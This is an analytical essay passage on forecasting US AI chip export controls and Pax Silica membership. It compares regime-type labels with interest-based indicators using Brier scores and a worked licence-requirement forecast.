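Delay is the most useful of these predictions. Forecasts for any date in the next few months should give a large share of the probability to Singapore still being undecided about joining China's AI organization, whatever it eventually chooses. But Tran's three strategies cover almost everything a middle power could do short of joining one side outright, so a state following one of them is weak support for the theory.

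Regime type predicted membership fairly well when one government or a small group chose whom to invite, as with Pax Silica and the network of AI safety institutes. It predicted signatures badly at the summits, where the hosts wanted as many as possible. Officials probably think in terms of regime type when they choose whom to invite. They don't always do so when they write regulations, since regime type didn't help predict the five countries that BIS added to its chip licence list in November 2026.

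### Reading interests off after the event

Counting only the rows with an indicator that was public before the decision addresses the objection that an analyst can find an interest to fit any outcome.

Five of the six rows pass because they rely on evidence that was public beforehand. For example, chipmaking companies had published their sales in China, and the UAE had announced its investment pledge before Trump visited. The row on AI risk agreements is excluded because nobody had published a measure of how much either government feared an AI accident. The best evidence was the number of agreements at earlier presidential meetings, which neither model uses. Without that row, the interest model leads by two to one.

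The rule still leaves a choice of measures, and the result for chip sales depends on which one a forecaster picks. A forecaster could have watched China's export controls on rare earths instead of the shortages they caused. Both were public, and both measure China's power to retaliate. But the controls were in force when Washington tightened its limits in April 2025 and November 2026, so this forecaster would have wrongly expected restraint both times. Five of the seven predictions would then be right, the same as for the label, and the two models would tie at one win each.

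The best protection is a forecast published in advance. Two from the launch of Pax Silica are specific enough to check. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* expected members to benefit from advanced chips and get "respite from various export controls". This forecast was based on membership of a camp, and it failed for Singapore, a founding member that BIS put under a new licence requirement within a year.

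The other forecast was based on what each country supplies. An academic at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that Australia was included for its minerals, and Japan and South Korea for their chip factories. The academic described the Netherlands and the UAE as an "outer ring" of contributors. Experts expected the inner circle to expand soon. The UAE signed about two weeks later, but the Netherlands still hasn't.

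Governments sometimes publish an indicator. The January 2026 rule that made H200 sales possible (Federal Register, 2026) requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that making chips for China won't take factory capacity from American customers who want similar or better ones. A forecaster can therefore decide beforehand how long a wait would count as a shortage, then track how long American buyers wait for their orders.

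### Who counts as a threat

Constructivists instead object that the scorecard credits interests for policies that identity helps explain. American officials restrict chip exports to China because they consider China dangerous, and that judgement depends partly on what kind of state they think it is.

An Oxford thesis helps to separate the two. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, starts from the problem that a chip in a Chinese data centre could run a shopping assistant or help design a missile, and a foreign government can't easily find out which. Kot calls the ease of telling civilian from military uses "dual-use distinguishability". Earlier research looked mainly at the technology. Kot argues that distinguishability also depends on two features of the country that has it:

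- **State-business relations:** how far private companies have to put the state's aims before their own. A company that can't refuse the state may have to hand over technology it bought for civilian use.
- **Civil-military integration:** how closely the civilian and defence industries are connected. The closer they are, the more likely it is that a civilian advance will reach the armed forces.

When outsiders can't tell the uses apart, they restrict trade as a precaution. The other country sees the restrictions as hostile and builds up its own industry, which looks like a further threat. Theorists call this a security dilemma because each side's effort to protect itself makes the other feel less safe, even if neither plans to attack.

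Kot follows American export controls on China from the 1990s onward. Washington's policy was to approve technology for civilian users and refuse exports that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. This worked only if officials could tell civilian users from military ones. Officials became less confident that they could as Xi's government tied companies, universities and the armed forces more closely together, and they eventually replaced much of the case-by-case approach with limits on China as a whole.

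The constructivists are partly right, since a state's hold over its companies is a feature of its political system. But in China that hold has changed a great deal under the same ruling party. Under Mao, defence needs dominated production. China later developed what Kot, borrowing a term from other scholars, calls "state-permeated capitalism", in which the state steers private as well as public money. A forecaster can track this change through company law and military purchasing, for instance, and will learn more from it than from the word "communist".

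State control alone can't explain American policy either. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42 and the Saudi state owns Humain, so both companies are at least as close to their governments as Alibaba is to Beijing. Washington still licensed tens of thousands of advanced chips for them. The Gulf states' armed forces don't threaten the United States, so it matters less if their militaries use chips meant for civilians.

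Kot acknowledges that a single case can't show whether the theory holds elsewhere, and warns against a false contrast between free-market America and state-run China. Chinese officials who questioned Nvidia about hidden backdoors in the H20 were also worried about a foreign company's ties to its government. Causation could run the other way if American officials first decided that China was a rival and then looked for military links. Kot also considers whether the relationship is spurious.

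The objection matters most for the allies, because fear of China helps explain why the Netherlands and Japan gave up some profitable exports. A reader who thinks that fear comes from China's political system would score that row as a win for the label instead of a draw. The objection matters less for the rows on magnets and investment, because a magnet shortage stops a car factory whoever governs China, and an investment pledge is worth the same whether it comes from a monarchy or a republic.

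### Surprising cases and routine ones

People study these six cases partly because governments did things that few had expected, so the selection makes the identity label look like a worse predictor than it is. People write little about the months in which Washington keeps denying China the best American chips, even though a forecast from the label is right in every one of them.

The chip controls give a rough idea of how much the score depends on whether it counts months or policy changes. Washington loosened its limits in two of the 50 months from October 2022 to November 2026. A standing prediction of "stay or tighten" was therefore right in 96 per cent of months but only 71 per cent of the seven changes.

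Suppose a label forecaster gives a 0.9 probability every time that the limits won't loosen. An interest forecaster usually gives 0.8, but drops to 0.4 when the indicators point to loosening, and the indicators are always right. These probabilities are invented, while the counts are real. The Brier scores, for which lower is better, are:

| What the forecasters predict | Label | Interests |
|---|---|---|
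| All 50 months | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Only the seven changes | 0.239 | 0.074 |

When the routine months are included, the label forecaster scores slightly better, but only because the interest forecaster is too cautious in those months. A forecaster who matched the label forecaster's 0.9 in those months and still dropped to 0.4 at the right times would score 0.016 and beat both. But real indicators give false alarms, and each one would worsen the interest forecaster's score.

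The relevant row of the table depends on what the forecast is for. A company planning next year's sales already knows the current rules and wants to know whether they will change. A journalist forecasting whether China will get Nvidia's best chip next month should simply predict that it won't.

The two tests that covered every country in the Democracy Index are better evidence for the objection, because nobody could pick out the surprising countries. All 18 countries in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule were democracies, and democracies were about six times as likely as other states to join Pax Silica. Regime type was a better predictor in these tests than in the cases that became famous.

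### Leaders, agencies and lobbyists

Both models treat a government as though it had one view. In November 2026, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump had approved action in May, in August and on 5 November against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its six sources said that Lutnick, who runs the Commerce Department, and Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, had resisted carrying out the action.

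Caputo and Curi report that at the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the heads of defence, trade and foreign policy all wanted the controls. Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump sided with the majority. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and didn't immediately comment on the other allegations.

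If this account is right, Bueno de Mesquita's weighted average would have misled a forecaster. On a scale where 0 means no action and 100 means full controls, four of the five officials were at 100 and Lutnick was at 0, so with equal weights the forecast is 80. The result was 0 for about six months after Trump first approved action. Lutnick had no formal veto, but his department had to issue the rules, and the average doesn't account for an official who can delay action by waiting.

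BIS released its remote-access rule four days after the report. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so the other agencies seem to have bypassed the delay. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that former officials also accused the department of failing to act on evidence of smuggling. Their account agrees with that of Caputo and Curi's sources, though former employees may have grievances.

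Lobbying fits the interest model in principle, since Moravcsik expects governments to represent powerful companies, but it is much harder to use in a forecast. Nvidia wanted access to China throughout, and sometimes got it. Kot discusses Hugo Meijer's book *Trading with the Enemy*, which explains American technology policy towards China since the Cold War as a contest between the "Control Hawks", "Pro-Trade" and "Run Faster" camps. This describes the arguments of 2026 well, but a forecaster needs to know which camp is about to win. Kot found only anecdotal evidence on how far technology companies can push a state into competing over AI.

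Changes of leader are easier to handle because elections have dates. Before the American election of 2024, a forecaster could have made one estimate for each candidate and weighted them by the odds of winning. If a large chip agreement with the Gulf had a 0.6 chance under Trump and 0.1 under Kamala Harris, and the race was even, the combined forecast would have been 0.35. (All three inputs are invented.)

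### A worked forecast: chip licences for Pax Silica members

Suppose someone wants to know whether, by the end of 2027, BIS will impose a licence requirement on advanced AI chips going to a particular Pax Silica member that doesn't have one now. The worldwide remote-access control doesn't count, because the question is about requirements on chips going to that country.

Pax Silica has 24 members besides the United States. Three of them, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE, were under American chip licensing before they joined. Of the other 21, BIS added only Singapore in the group's first year, a rate of about 5 per cent. The share of all 24 members now under a requirement, 17 per cent, is too high a starting point because it includes the three that were covered before they joined.

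The next step is to adjust for evidence about the particular country, using odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The adjustments here are illustrative:

- Suppose that 80 per cent of the countries BIS lists have a public case of diversion beforehand, compared with 20 per cent of those it doesn't list. A case then multiplies the odds by 4.
- Suppose that 80 per cent of the countries it lists have data centres owned by Chinese companies, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Such a data centre then multiplies the odds by 2.

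For a member with both, the calculation is:

- Starting odds: 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05
- Adjusted odds: 0.05 × 4 × 2 = 0.40
- Probability: 0.40 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.29

The two kinds of evidence overlap, since the diverted chips may have gone to a Chinese-owned data centre. If the second kind adds nothing to the first, the probability is only 17 per cent. The definition of a member matters about as much. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed for the whole EU, and 21 EU countries have not signed separately. Counting those 21 as members doubles the starting group to 42 and cuts the forecast from 29 to 16 per cent.

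A forecaster who uses only the label would reason that Washington doesn't restrict its partners, and might give every member a 2 per cent chance. The Brier scores for a member with both kinds of evidence would be:

| Forecast | Probability | Score if BIS lists the country | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Indicators | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The label forecast will probably score better on this one question, since even the indicator forecast implies a 71 per cent chance that BIS won't list the country. Across many countries with both kinds of evidence, the indicator forecast will score better if BIS lists more than about 15.5 per cent of them, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

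A fairer comparison would cover all 20 members that have no requirement. Suppose two of them have both kinds of evidence and the rest have neither, so that each of the rest gets a probability of about 0.4 per cent. If BIS lists one of the two, the indicators average 0.03 and the label 0.05. The label scores better by 0.0004 to 0.008 if BIS lists nobody, and by 0.05 to 0.06 if it lists one of the other eighteen. Such surprises do happen. Almost nobody would have expected BIS to list Brazil, which is outside Pax Silica, in November 2026. A forecaster should therefore probably give even the safest-looking member more than 0.4 per cent.

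The forecast also needs a rule for requirements that BIS later removes. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS is taking public comments on its new rule until 19 January 2027, so the list could change soon. Singapore is already trying to improve its position. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that it has agreed to keep in touch with Washington about the investigations involving Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro. According to Tham's *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026), Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could help American officials check how companies there use the chips. The two governments will also discuss "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). If BIS takes Singapore off the list in 2027, Singapore will still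 count in a question about which members BIS "placed" there, but not in one about which members remain.

The formula gives Japan a 29 per cent chance of a licence requirement, because Tencent reportedly used Blackwell chips in Osaka and Chinese cloud companies run data centres in the country. That seems far too high for a close ally with strict export controls, especially since BIS left Japan off the list in November 2026, when the Osaka report was almost a year old. To lower the number, a forecaster would have to add a measure of how well Japan enforces its controls, or put the label "ally" back into the forecast.
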